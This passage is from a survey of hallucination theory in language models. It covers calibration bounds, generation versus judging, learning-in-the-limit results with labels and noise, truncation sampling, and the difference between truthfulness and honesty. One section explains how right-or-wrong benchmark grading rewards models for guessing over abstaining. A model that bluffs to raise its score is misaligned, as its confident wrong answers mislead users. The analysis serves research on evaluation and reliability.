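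The bound cannot be much higher. Kalai and Vempala describe an algorithm that picks a random unseen statement 20 percent of the time and a random fact from its data otherwise. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and at most 20 percent of its outputs are false. Yet it is a very poor language model because it ignores how often each fact appeared, so good calibration alone does not make a language model good.

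The pressure to hallucinate doesn't apply to facts that texts mention often, such as the capital of France, or to facts a model can work out without having seen them, such as 17 being less than 124,398. References to published articles usually appear in several places too, so Kalai and Vempala conclude that invented references must have some other cause, such as a model's limited capacity.

### From generating answers to judging them

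Kalai and Vempala's setting has no questions and no option to decline to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) adds both. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The paper's main result is that generating valid outputs is at least as hard as judging whether an output is valid.

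The judging task is a test in which half of the items are true statements, drawn as in the training data, and the other half are falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this test. If there are E possible falsehoods, the model counts as judging a statement valid when it gives it a probability above 1/E. For V valid statements, Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 · (share of test items misjudged) − V/E − δ.

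Here δ is a simple measure of miscalibration. It compares how often the model assigns a probability above 1/E to its own outputs and to texts from the training distribution.

Suppose there are 10 equally common truths and 1,000 falsehoods, and the training data contain 8 of the truths. A calibrated model could give each of these 8 a 10 percent probability and spread the remaining 20 percent evenly over the other 1,002 statements. Each of those gets about 0.02 percent, below the 0.1 percent threshold, so the model misclassifies the two unseen truths, which make up 10 percent of the test. The formula gives an error rate of at least 20 − 1 − 0 = 19 percent, and the actual rate is just under 20 percent.

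The proof has a separate case for each kind of misjudgement. If the model judges a falsehood valid, it gives that falsehood a probability above 1/E, more than twice the falsehood's share of the test. If the model judges truths invalid, as in the example, calibration still requires it to give the low-rated statements about as much total probability as they have in the data. Most of that probability goes to the falsehoods among them.

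Now take a second model that divides all its probability among the 8 truths it has seen. It never makes an error, and δ is 20 percent, so the formula no longer requires any errors. But it also never produces the other 2 truths.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are in this sense inevitable only for *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have had no post-training. Next-word prediction discourages the second model's strategy, because a model's training score becomes infinitely bad if it gives zero probability to a text that then appears. More generally, if δ were not zero, multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by some common factor and rescaling the total to 1 would improve the score. Training that can make this simple adjustment should leave δ small.

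Including training examples in which people answer "I don't know" does not solve the problem. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of the once-seen bound for training data with any number of such answers. If 20 percent of a billion training examples are birthdays that appear only once, a calibrated model gets at least about 19 percent of its answers wrong. With a million examples, the bound is only about 8 percent, because its error terms shrink slowly as the data grows. A calibrated model learns how often people decline to answer, but it can do so without learning which answers it lacks.

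The judging formula also covers errors that a better model would avoid. An older type of model that uses only the last two words cannot determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind". If the sentence is equally likely to start with "She" or "He", the model errs at least half the time. A model that uses the whole sentence can avoid this error, but a better design cannot supply a birthday missing from the data.

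### Reducing errors by disturbing calibration

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the once-seen bound by training models on data in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. They first used very simple models that choose each item in a list based only on the item before it. The lists contained facts about films, such as an actor, a director and a year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. The bound allows the hallucination rate to be lower than the share of facts seen once because miscalibration also rose.

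They then held the share of once-seen facts fixed and made the models less calibrated by giving extra weight to a small random sample of the training examples. In some cases, giving extra weight to about 6 percent of the examples halved the hallucination rate of the simple models. They also trained four small language models on 10,000 invented biographies. For one of them, T5-Small, repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times in the last third of training cut the hallucination rate by about 40 percent.

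The effect depended on the type of model and the timing of the repetition. Late repetition helped both versions of T5 but increased hallucination in both versions of GPT-2, which improved by 8 to 10 percent when the repetition came first. Repeating examples at both stages had little or no effect on any of the four models. Miscalibration alone is therefore not enough to reduce hallucination, because it lowers the minimum rate that the theorem guarantees, but the actual rate falls only if probability moves from falsehoods to facts.

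But after late repetition, T5-Small stopped improving at direct questions about the biographies, while a normally trained model kept improving slowly. Miao and Kearns attribute the lower hallucination rate to a shift of probability towards facts the model has learned with high confidence, and they warn that a model may produce the repeated facts more often whenever it generates freely. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from narrower output.

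### The risk in saying anything new

A model might avoid hallucination by being miscalibrated in some cleverer way. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that this is almost impossible in Kalai and Vempala's setting unless the model stops producing anything new. They define the *innovation rate* as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. Since the data contain only truths, every hallucination is an innovation. Conversely, if there are at most K facts and U statements outside the data, then with probability at least 1 − q,

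hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate · (1 − K/(qU)).

If there are 1,000 facts and a billion unseen statements, and q is 1 percent, falsehoods receive at least 99.99 percent of the probability that the model assigns to new statements.

Das and Srivastava describe the model's options as "scatter or spike". If the model spreads its probability over many new statements, most of them are false because falsehoods are so common. If it concentrates on a few, it has almost certainly picked the wrong ones. More training data does not help as long as the innovation rate stays the same.

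The conclusion follows quickly from the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption is reasonable for facts like people's lunches and birthdays, but it rules out learning a pattern. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator eventually produces something new at every step without making errors, because its candidate languages connect the strings it has seen with those it hasn't. Arbitrary facts have no such connection, so a model can cover the unseen truths only by also producing a huge number of falsehoods.

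Das and Srivastava also tried a case where their assumption probably fails. They trained simple models, which choose each word based on the preceding one to six words, on 2,350 customer reviews. A human and four language models judged whether each output could be a review. For every judge, the share of failures closely followed the innovation rate. But this is weak evidence about modern models, because such simple models mostly produce gibberish when they depart from their training data. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's outputs might allow innovation with less hallucination.

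### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain where it would otherwise invent an answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage abstaining. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. If a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, any guess that might be right scores better on average than abstaining, even a random birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being correct.

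OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates this with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52 percent of the questions, answered 22 percent correctly, and got 26 percent wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1 percent, answered 24 percent correctly, and got 75 percent wrong. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini higher, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

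A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p)L,

which is above zero exactly when p > L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, the grader sets L/(1 + L) = t, which gives L = t/(1 − t). The table applies the rule to a model that is 60 percent sure of its answer.

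| Confidence threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Giving t points for an abstention and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

Exams have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question and using this format in the main benchmarks instead of in separate hallucination tests. A model given the penalty can guess when it is small and abstain when it is large, so one model could do best at every confidence threshold. If the penalty is unstated, the model has to answer the same way at every threshold. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold.

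### What abstaining leaves out

"I don't know" is never a false statement about the world, but it covers none of the facts in question. To show that hallucination is avoidable, Kalai and colleagues describe a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise answers "I don't know". The program makes no errors, but it leaves out nearly everything that a language model is useful for. One could therefore object that abstaining avoids errors only by giving up coverage, so the conflict between validity and coverage remains.

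The natural reply is that a model that abstains withholds only what it cannot tell from falsehood. In the example with 10 truths, a model that stays within its data gives up two truths, which it could have produced only by drawing from 1,002 statements it could not tell apart. This reply seems right for arbitrary facts that the model has never seen, because the model could not have covered them at a reasonable error rate.

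The reply is weaker when the model has partial knowledge. With a threshold of 75 percent, a model that is 70 percent sure abstains, even though it would be right seven times out of ten. The *Nature* paper's results for GPT-5-mini give a rough idea of how much a model withholds. With ordinary instructions, it abstained on 63.2 percent of SimpleQA questions, got 16.0 percent right and got 20.8 percent wrong. When the instructions said that only correct answers would earn credit, it abstained on 1.5 percent, got 21.8 percent right and got 76.7 percent wrong. The extra answers were wrong about ten times as often as they were right.

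A second experiment, run in February 2026, shows a less favorable tradeoff. Kalai and colleagues had each of four models answer every SimpleQA question twice and abstain if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The percentages below are calculated from the scores they report with and without a penalty of 1.

| Model | Right answers without the check | Right answers with the check | Wrong answers without the check | Wrong answers with the check |
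|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check eliminated about two to four wrong answers for each right answer it lost. This lowers the score when wrong answers carry no penalty and raises it when the penalty is 1. When Kalai and colleagues stated the penalty in the question, the method improved the scores at every penalty they tried. But at a penalty of zero, they had changed the method to choose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

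The models were also poor at deciding when to abstain. When the instructions stated a penalty of 3 or 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

How much coverage a model must give up thus depends on how well it can distinguish the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. OpenAI argues that this can be easy even for a small model. A model with no ability in Māori can decline any question in Māori, whereas a model with some ability has to estimate its confidence in each answer.

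Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, give a reason to expect difficulty within familiar subjects. They assume that a model has seen every true fact in training and may treat everything else as false, so its only problem is limited memory. The facts are random, like phone numbers, and falsehoods vastly outnumber them.

If the model must recognise every fact but may wrongly accept a share ε of falsehoods, it needs about log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. Accepting 1 percent of falsehoods takes about 6.6 bits, and each halving of that share takes one more. To accept none, the model needs memory per fact that grows without limit as the ratio of falsehoods to facts grows. Forgetting some facts saves memory, which the model can use to accept fewer falsehoods. By Guo and Li's formula, forgetting half of the facts can reduce the share accepted from 1 in 100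 to 1 in 40,000 with the same total memory.

A stricter rule for abstaining therefore produces fewer false answers but more forgotten or withheld facts, and it cannot reduce both below what the memory allows. Guo and Li also prove that, under a standard training score, a model with limited memory does best by being confident in every fact and equally confident in some falsehoods. It would score worse with systematic forgetting or general uncertainty. They observed the same tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger models fine-tuned on book identification numbers.

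The two arguments are compatible, because a model can recognise a question in Māori as unfamiliar without storing any particular fact, while a false phone number looks just like a real one. Guo and Li's limit also applies only to facts that the model has to store itself. A model that can look facts up in an external database does not have to choose between forgetting facts and inventing them.

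## Whether examples of false outputs remove the conflict

The impossibility theorems on full coverage assume that the learner receives only valid strings. If it also receives invalid strings labeled as invalid, the impossibility disappears for every countable collection.

Kalavasis and colleagues build on a result from Gold's 1967 paper. In this version of the game, the adversary lists every possible string, valid or not, and labels each one truthfully. The learner names the first candidate on its list that agrees with all the labels so far. Truthful labels never rule out the target, but each wrong candidate ahead of it differs from it on some string, and the label on that string eventually rules that candidate out. Only finitely many candidates come before the target, so the learner eventually reaches it and names it from then on.

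In the integer family, L_i starts at −i, so labeling −5 as invalid rules out Z and every L_i with i of at least 5. Labeling −4 as valid rules out L_0 to L_3, which leaves only L_4. If the list begins Z, L_0, L_1, …, the learner names Z until the first invalid string arrives, then names the smallest candidate that fits. Valid examples alone could never trigger this switch, because Z contains all of them.

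Without examples of false outputs, the adversary could show 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on as if the target were L_0, and then reveal −1 once the learner had committed to L_0. With these examples, any complete sequence for L_0 must eventually label −1 as invalid, and after that the adversary can no longer switch the target to Z.

Once the learner identifies the target correctly at every step, a generator can output any unseen string from the target, giving full coverage with no further errors. Kalavasis and colleagues show that this also works with random examples, provided that every string, valid or invalid, has some chance of appearing with its label. The probability of failure then falls at the exponential rate e^(−n), which is the best possible. With valid examples alone, their general method is slightly slower, even on identifiable collections, because the right batch size is unknown without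 labels.

Labels don't help with some uncountable collections. If any infinite set of strings could be the target, the adversary can label each output invalid as soon as the generator produces it, and label some other new string valid. Arbitrary facts pose a similar problem, because learning that one person was not born on 3 March gives no information about anyone else's birthday.

### Detecting hallucinations

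Karbasi and colleagues use a similar game to study whether a detector can tell if an existing model ever produces false outputs, which sounds easier than building a model that never does. The adversary picks a target and a set G, which stands for everything the model can output. At each step, the detector sees a string from the target, checks whether some strings of its choice belong to G, and declares whether G contains anything invalid. It succeeds if its verdict is right from some step on.

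Karbasi and colleagues prove that with valid examples alone, hallucination detection is possible for exactly those collections that a learner can identify. If a learner can identify the target, the detector checks the first t possible strings at step t and reports a hallucination if any of them is in the model's output set G but not in the learner's current guess. Conversely, a learner can identify the target by running a detector on each candidate as if it were G, then guessing the first candidate that fits the examples and for which the detector reports no hallucination. For example, if the target is L_7, no example ever contradicts Z, but the detector must eventually report that Z contains invalid strings such as −8. Since no learner can identify the integer family, no detector can work on it either.

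With labelled examples, detection is possible for every countable collection. The detector reports a hallucination as soon as it finds a string in G that is labelled invalid. This method doesn't use the list of candidates, so it also works for uncountable collections. But it can't catch a false output until someone has labelled that exact string.

A practical detector has to generalise from labelled errors to new ones. On a countable collection, it could do this by first identifying the target from the labels. Karbasi and colleagues also point to a 2023 experiment in which a classifier, trained on sentences labelled correct or incorrect, used a language model's internal state to judge statements. The classifier significantly outperformed methods based on the model's probabilities.

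### Asking about particular strings

In Charikar and Pabbaraju's feedback model, the learner may choose one string at each step and is always told correctly whether it belongs to the target.

One question can reveal more than any fixed number of valid examples. In one collection of languages, each language consists of a finite block of positive numbers plus either all the negative even numbers or all the negative odd numbers. The blocks can be arbitrarily large, so the adversary can show a million valid numbers without revealing whether the negative even or negative odd numbers are valid, but asking whether −2 is valid reveals this.

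Butoi and Cotterell calculate how much questions can reduce the number of examples needed for finite collections. For three of their simplest regular languages, with ten states each, one question lowers the bound from 2^28 examples to 2^19, or about 524,000.

Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2026) prove in *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* that a learner that can keep asking questions forever can identify every countable collection. Their learner asks about all possible strings in order and names the first candidate that agrees with every answer and example. With the integers in the order 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on, the tenth question is about −5. If the target is L_4 and the candidates are listed as Z, L_0, L_1 and so on, the learner names L_4 from that question on, whatever order the examples arrive in.

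If the number of questions is capped, however, asking them makes no difference in the limit. Suppose a generator succeeds with at most 100 questions. A second generator can imitate it without asking any. At every step it reruns the first generator from the beginning and answers the questions itself, saying yes if the string in question is already among the examples and no otherwise. Some of the negative answers may be wrong, but each valid string eventually appears as an example, and the answer then changes to yes. Bai and colleagues show that the answers can change only finitely many times, so eventually they are all correct. They state the theorem for generation without a coverage requirement, but the same argument applies to full coverage because the imitation eventually matches the original completely.

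The integer family shows why a fixed number of questions isn't enough. Suppose the learner asks whether −1,000,000 is valid. If the answer is no, Z is ruled out and the cautious learner will succeed. If the answer is yes, the remaining candidates are Z and every L_i from L_1,000,000 on, so the learner faces the original problem again with one fewer question left.

### False examples among the valid ones

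All these results assume that the labels and answers are correct. Most work on data errors concerns a simpler problem, in which the learner gets no labels and some of its supposedly valid examples are false.

A finite number of false or missing examples does little harm. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) adds to the list of candidates every language that differs from a candidate by finitely many strings. The longer list is still countable, and one of its entries fits the flawed data exactly, so existing algorithms work on it. Since finite changes do not affect density, a generator can still guarantee that it covers half of the target. For the regular languages that Butoi and Cotterell study, each false example adds only the number of candidates to their bound on how many examples are needed.

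If there are infinitely many false examples but their share falls to zero, a generator can still eventually stop making errors on every countable collection, even if infinitely many valid strings never appear. But it may cover only a vanishing share of the valid strings. Suppose the target is either the primes or all positive whole numbers. The adversary shows primes, except that at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on it shows the smallest unused non-prime. The non-primes are false examples with a vanishing share if the target is the primes, and true examples if it is all the whole numbers. The generator sees the same sequence in both cases, so to stop making errors it must eventually output only primes, which are a vanishing share of the whole numbers. With clean data, a learner could tell the two targets apart, because non-primes would appear only if the target were all the whole numbers.

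The adversary in this example shows large numbers too early. Mehrotra and colleagues also study adversaries whose nth example, if valid, must be among the first M · n strings of the target, for some fixed M. The sequence of primes breaks this rule when the target is all the whole numbers, because the nth prime eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of n. Under the rule, a generator can cover nearly 1/(2M) of the target even when a vanishing share of the examples is false. Mehrotra and colleagues compare the rule to curriculum learning, in which a model is trained on easy examples before hard ones.

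If a constant share of the examples may be false, even one percent, some collections of candidates make it impossible for the generator to stop making errors. Suppose there are 101 candidates, each leaving out the numbers with a different remainder when divided by 101. If the adversary shows 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, about one example in 101 is false whichever candidate is the target. At least one remainder must occur infinitely often among the generator's outputs, and if the target is the candidate that leaves out that remainder, the errors never end. Mehrotra and colleagues show that with 100 candidates or fewer, one percent of false examples would not prevent generation.

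The table summarises what a generator can guarantee on every countable collection.

| False examples | Can errors still end? | Guaranteed share of the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1/2 |
| Finitely many | Yes | 1/2 |
| A share that falls to zero | Yes | None |
| A share that falls to zero, with examples roughly in order | Yes | Nearly 1/(2M) |
| A constant share | No | None |

On uncountable collections, one false example can make generation impossible. Bai and colleagues construct a collection with two kinds of language. The first kind contains 0 and every integer from some point upward, while the second lacks 0 and contains every negative integer. Any other integers may or may not belong. With clean data, a generator can succeed by outputting negative numbers until 0 appears and ever larger positive numbers afterwards. If one example may be false, the appearance of 0 no longer reliably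 identifies the kind of language, and no other strategy works. Bai and colleagues vary this construction to show that each additional false example makes generation impossible on some further collection.

The result differs when the time by which errors must end cannot depend on the order of the examples. *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (Li and Zhang, 2026) finds that one false example then makes some collections impossible to generate from, but any larger finite number has no further effect.

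### Whether human feedback plays this role

Kalavasis and colleagues take their results as evidence that models need human feedback in post-training. Karbasi and colleagues argue that their theorem helps explain the success of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. But these judgements differ in several ways from the labels in Gold's game.

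Raters see only what the model produces, whereas Gold's adversary labels every string, but ratings of the model's outputs can be enough. Suppose a generator always outputs the smallest unused string of the first candidate that fits all its examples and ratings. If that candidate contains invalid strings, the generator eventually outputs one, and the rating rules the candidate out. Each error eliminates a candidate, so if the target is tenth on the list, the generator makes at most nine errors before it settles on the target and can cover all of it. Without ratings, the same rule gets stuck on Z. Bai and colleagues' generator with feedback likewise asks only about strings that it also outputs.

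However, this works only if the generator sometimes produces outputs that might be false. On the integer family, a generator that outputs only numbers above its lowest example has every output rated valid, so it can't learn from the ratings whether lower numbers are valid.

Human feedback is also finite, and by the theorem on limited questions, no fixed number of ratings can remove the conflict on the integer family. Ratings are still worth collecting because they can greatly reduce the number of examples needed, as they do in Butoi and Cotterell's finite collections. This benefit is different from the one that Kalavasis and colleagues derive from Gold's theorem.

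Raters also make mistakes. If they mislabel only finitely many strings, Mehrotra and colleagues' longer list of candidates works for labelled data too, and only the mislabelled strings can cause lasting errors or omissions. Systematic mistakes are worse. Suppose the target is L_7, but the raters approve every integer because they all sound plausible. Their ratings are exactly what truthful raters would give if the target were Z. The generator therefore settles on Z and can go on producing invalid numbers forever, and further ratings from the same people won't correct it.

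People often give feedback by comparing two outputs instead of labelling each one. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* studies pairs in which exactly one string is valid, but the learner isn't told which. Such pairs can be less informative than valid examples. The pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and so on fit both the odd numbers and the even numbers, although a single valid example would rule one of them out. An ordinary preference does show which output the rater liked better, but both outputs may be true or both may be false.

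But wrong pairs can do less harm than false examples. If each candidate lacks exactly one string, every correct pair contains the string that the target lacks, so a learner can find that string despite any finite number of wrong pairs. A learner that sees only supposedly valid examples fails if even one of them may be false, because the adversary can list every string, whichever candidate is the target. However, if the number of wrong pairs may grow without limit, even slowly, the adversary can make any two candidates indistinguishable.

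Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether hallucination detection remains possible with noisy labels, and how many labelled errors it requires. Their argument for human feedback therefore relies on a theorem that assumes every label is correct and every false string is eventually labelled.

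## Whether the theorems apply to trained language models

The theorems on full coverage are about learners, lists of candidate languages and endless sequences of examples. To turn them into a warning about real models, one needs an argument with at least five premises:

1. For many collections of candidate languages, no learner that sees only valid examples can come to cover every valid string without also being able to produce invalid ones.
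2. Training a language model is a case of this learning problem.
3. What matters about a model is the set of texts it could produce, however rarely.
4. The invalid texts are the false ones, so training for truthfulness means removing invalid texts from the model's output.
5. A model is less useful if it cannot produce every valid text.

Therefore, truthfulness training necessarily narrows useful output.

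The first premise is a theorem, and the other four are claims about models and their users. Even if all five were true, the conclusion would not follow. The theorem rules out a perfect result on both counts, but a model that is far from perfect on both can improve on one without getting worse on the other. For example, if the target is L_7, a generator that outputs −8 and every number from 100 upward can drop −8 without losing any valid numbers. The premises might still support a weaker conclusion, such as that truthfulness training tends to narrow useful output, so they are worth testing.

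### How training differs from the game

Kalavasis and colleagues' theorem covers any system that produces text token by token, whatever its architecture. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call their starting point assumption-free, and so do Kleinberg and Wei. That is fair for architecture and the order of the data, but the game has other assumptions. Those Butoi and Cotterell list include that the target is in the collection, that every string is either valid or invalid, and that feedback is truthful. They concede that a language model trained on a real corpus may not satisfy these assumptions, but they find them reasonable when outputs must fit a fixed grammar or data format, because a program can then check each output.

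The most obvious difference between the theorems and real training is that the theorems assume an adversary. Kalavasis and colleagues partly answer Johnson's complaint that real learners don't face one, by proving that full coverage stays impossible when examples arrive at random. They show that every generator fails on some probability distribution, so the adversary no longer picks the order of the examples but still picks the distribution. But nobody picked the distribution of human writing to defeat a particular learner.

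Some knowledge of the distribution can let a learner conclude that an output is invalid because it hasn't appeared. Suppose a learner on the integer family knows that each number from −100 to 100, if valid, makes up at least one example in a thousand. After 20,000 random examples without −8, it can safely conclude that −8 is invalid, because the chance of not seeing a valid −8 in that many examples is about two in a billion. If the learner knew a minimum frequency for every integer, it could identify the target. Real text has no such guarantee, but it has many regularities that a worst-case theorem leaves out.

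Positive results are safer to apply to trained models than impossibility results in this respect. A method that works against every adversary also works on data that no adversary chose, but a task that is impossible in the worst case may be easy in ordinary cases. Kleinberg and Mullainathan draw on their own positive result when they argue that generation doesn't fundamentally require statistical regularities. They see no reason why practical systems shouldn't use the regularities that exist.

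A more basic problem with applying the impossibility theorem to truthfulness training is that the theorem assumes learning from valid examples alone, while this training usually adds information about which outputs are false. With enough correct labels of that kind, a learner can achieve full coverage without lasting error on every countable collection. Kalavasis and colleagues give this as the reason their result is not a dead end. Real labels fall short of that ideal, but they still give the learner more information if they are mostly right.

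The theorems about infinite languages don't strictly apply to a model with a length limit, which has finitely many possible outputs, but treating those outputs as infinite is the better approximation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens. A learner could in principle wait until it had seen every valid text, but 10^470 is far beyond the size of any training set.

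A better objection is that results in the limit don't show how well a generator performs after a given amount of training. They can make generation look easier or harder than it is. The pattern languages are identifiable, so a generator can eventually cover them fully without error. Yet Arenas and colleagues construct two patterns, one of 880 symbols and one of two, for which a million distinct examples may not be enough to guarantee a single valid new string. On the other hand, a generator may need a huge number of examples before its last error and still make very few errors in total. Butoi and Cotterell cite a theorem that for any finite collection of n candidate languages, some generator makes at most log₂ n errors in total. For a million candidates, that is at most 19 errors. Arenas and colleagues suggest that generation may be tractable in practice if the languages involved don't share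 large but finite sets of strings.

The theorems let the learner keep every example, an advantage real systems don't have. In *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory*, Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues (2026) start with a generator that reacts only to the latest example. If it may output a whole set of strings at a time, and no example repeats forever, it can still eventually stop making errors on every countable collection of candidate languages. But with 11 candidates, the best general guarantee is that its output set covers 1/252 of the target at infinitely many steps. Remembering the last thousand examples does not improve this, because the adversary can put long stretches of uninformative examples between the informative ones. Keeping five examples of its own choice raises the guarantee to at least 1/10, and keeping nine raises it to the whole target.

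Every finite collection is identifiable, so a learner with full memory would cover the whole target, and the loss of coverage here comes only from limited memory. A trained model is somewhere between the full-memory and limited-memory learners. It doesn't store its examples, but all of them have left some trace in its parameters, and neither version of the game describes that very well.

Finally, users give prompts. This makes little formal difference, because one can treat a prompt and its answer as a single string. Butoi and Cotterell define the valid continuations of a prompt p in a language L as the set L^p = {x : px ∈ L}. Their bounds then count examples that begin with p itself, so they help little with a prompt that nobody has typed before. Prompts also change what coverage means. A question about the capital of France has one right answer in many wordings, so a model that always answers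 "Paris" in the same words doesn't cover L^p but still gives every user the right answer. A request for a short story has many valid answers that differ in more than wording, so coverage matters more there. Coverage also has to be judged prompt by prompt, because a model that refuses every medical question may still cover most valid texts overall.

### Possible outputs and probable ones

The theorems judge a generator by everything it could produce. For a standard language model, that set is trivial. At each step the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities:

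p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

Language models convert scores into probabilities with an exponential, which is never zero, so apart from rounding, every token and therefore every possible text has some probability. By the strict definition, such a model has full coverage and is never error-free, before or after truthfulness training. Training might lower a false answer's score to 30 below the best one, leaving it a probability of less than one in ten trillion, but the model still wouldn't count as error-free. Similarly, a model that has collapsed to producing the same sentence 999,999 times in a million still has full coverage.

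To do better, one has to measure probabilities. A common measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which compares the distribution of the data, P, with that of the model, G:

KL(P‖G) = Σ P(x) · log₂(P(x)/G(x)).

The order matters. KL(P‖G) penalizes omission and is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that occurs in the data. The reverse, KL(G‖P), penalizes error and is infinite if the model can produce anything that has zero probability in the data. Kalavasis and colleagues relate their definitions of coverage and validity to these two infinities. Suppose a question has four valid answers, each equally common in the data:

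| Model's probabilities for the four valid answers | Probability of an invalid answer | KL(P‖G), omission | KL(G‖P), error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third each for three, none for the fourth | 0 | Infinite | 0.42 bits |
| 20% each | 20% | 0.32 bits | Infinite |
| Just under 25% each | One in a billion | Almost 0 | Infinite |
| 97% for one, 1% for each of the others | 0 | 2.99 bits | 1.76 bits |

The third model is nearly perfect, but the strict definition puts it in the same class as the second, which is wrong a fifth of the time. The fourth passes both strict tests, though users would find it repetitive.

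If outputs count by their probability, the conflict can disappear as the training data grows without limit. A model that only repeats randomly chosen training examples, all of them true, never makes an error. As random examples accumulate, the total probability of the valid outputs it hasn't seen falls to zero, whatever the collection. This model is useless for writing anything new, and with any realistic amount of data it would miss nearly all the probability of long texts, because nearly every long text occurs only once. But it shows that the conflict over probable outputs comes from limited data, unlike the conflict over possible outputs, which persists with any amount of data. This is why Kalai and Vempala could measure the conflict over probable outputs by counting facts seen once.

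Next-word training minimizes KL(P‖G), the direction of KL divergence that penalizes omission. In *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) describe the resulting next-word distribution as a mixture. Most of the probability follows the true distribution, and a small remainder is spread almost evenly over the whole vocabulary to guard against unexpected words. This remainder improves the training score but damages long texts. If one token in a thousand comes from it, about 63 percent of 1,000-token texts contain at least one such token. Hewitt and colleagues show with a very simple model that a single such word can turn everything after it into gibberish, because the model has never seen the resulting sequence.

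*Cut-off sampling*, or truncation sampling, removes this remainder by setting the probability of unlikely words to zero at each step. The model can then no longer produce every text, so the strict definitions become relevant. One common rule, top-p sampling, keeps only as many of the most likely words as it takes to reach a total probability of p. GPT-2 large, an early OpenAI model, gives "Trump" a probability of 96 percent after "Donald" at the start of a document. With p at 95 percent, the rule removes every other word, so the model cannot begin a document with "Donald Duck". It therefore omits infinitely many valid texts and fails even approximate coverage.

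Hewitt and colleagues propose a gentler rule, which removes a word only if its probability is both below a small fixed threshold and low compared with what is typical at that point in the text. If their mixture description is right and its constants are known, a rule of this form removes every invalid word and cuts no more than that guarantee requires. It may still remove some valid words, since a valid word can have an arbitrarily low probability. Validity and coverage therefore conflict here too, even without an adversary, because the rule cannot distinguish very unlikely valid words from invalid ones. *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (2023) similarly attributes the success of such rules to a shift from recall, which training favours, towards precision, which is arguably the higher priority when a system generates text.

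None of this makes a model truthful. A false date of birth consists of perfectly likely words, and a cut-off leaves it alone.

### Validity, truth and honesty

The theorems apply to truthfulness only if "valid" means true. If it only means grammatical, a false sentence such as "Madrid is the capital of France" counts as valid.

Much of what people write is not a plain statement of fact. Suppose a model cannot determine whether a woman was born in March or in May. "She was born in March" may be false, but "She was born in March or May" is true either way. "If the parish register is right, she was born in March" is also true, provided the register gives that month. A story in which she is born in March makes no claim about the real woman. Truthfulness training can remove only the unqualified claim and leave the model able to produce the other three.

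But hedging can make a model's answers uninformative. If the model has no idea when someone was born, "She may have been born in March" is valid, but so is the same sentence with any other month, and the twelve sentences together give the reader no information. A model that hedges everything is about as useful as one that always abstains. Stated probabilities are better because one can check them against how often the model is right.

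The theory is least suited to statements like "I don't know when she was born", whose truth depends on what the model has learned. Their truth can differ between models, and a true one can become false during training. The game can't represent this because it fixes the set of valid strings before learning starts.

Whether the theorems apply also depends on whether a model is being trained for truthfulness or honesty. A model is truthful if its statements match the world, and honest if they match what it internally represents as true. A model trained on an outdated atlas may name the wrong capital and still be honest. Kalavasis and colleagues don't count miscalculations or errors copied from the training data as hallucinations, although anyone training for truthfulness would want to remove both. Training for honesty alone only requires a model's outputs to agree with its internal state. A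 model can do that without identifying the target language, so the theorems don't limit it.

### How much coverage users need

Full coverage is a strange measure of usefulness because it gives every valid string the same weight. A model that never writes a text of more than a million words omits infinitely many valid texts, so it fails both exact and approximate coverage, though hardly anyone would notice. Approximate coverage can also be far too lenient. With a finite vocabulary, there are only finitely many texts of up to 1,000 words, so a generator could omit all of them and still achieve approximate coverage. Kleinberg and Wei's ranking by importance helps less than one might expect, because density is a limit and stays the same if a generator drops the first trillion strings on the list.

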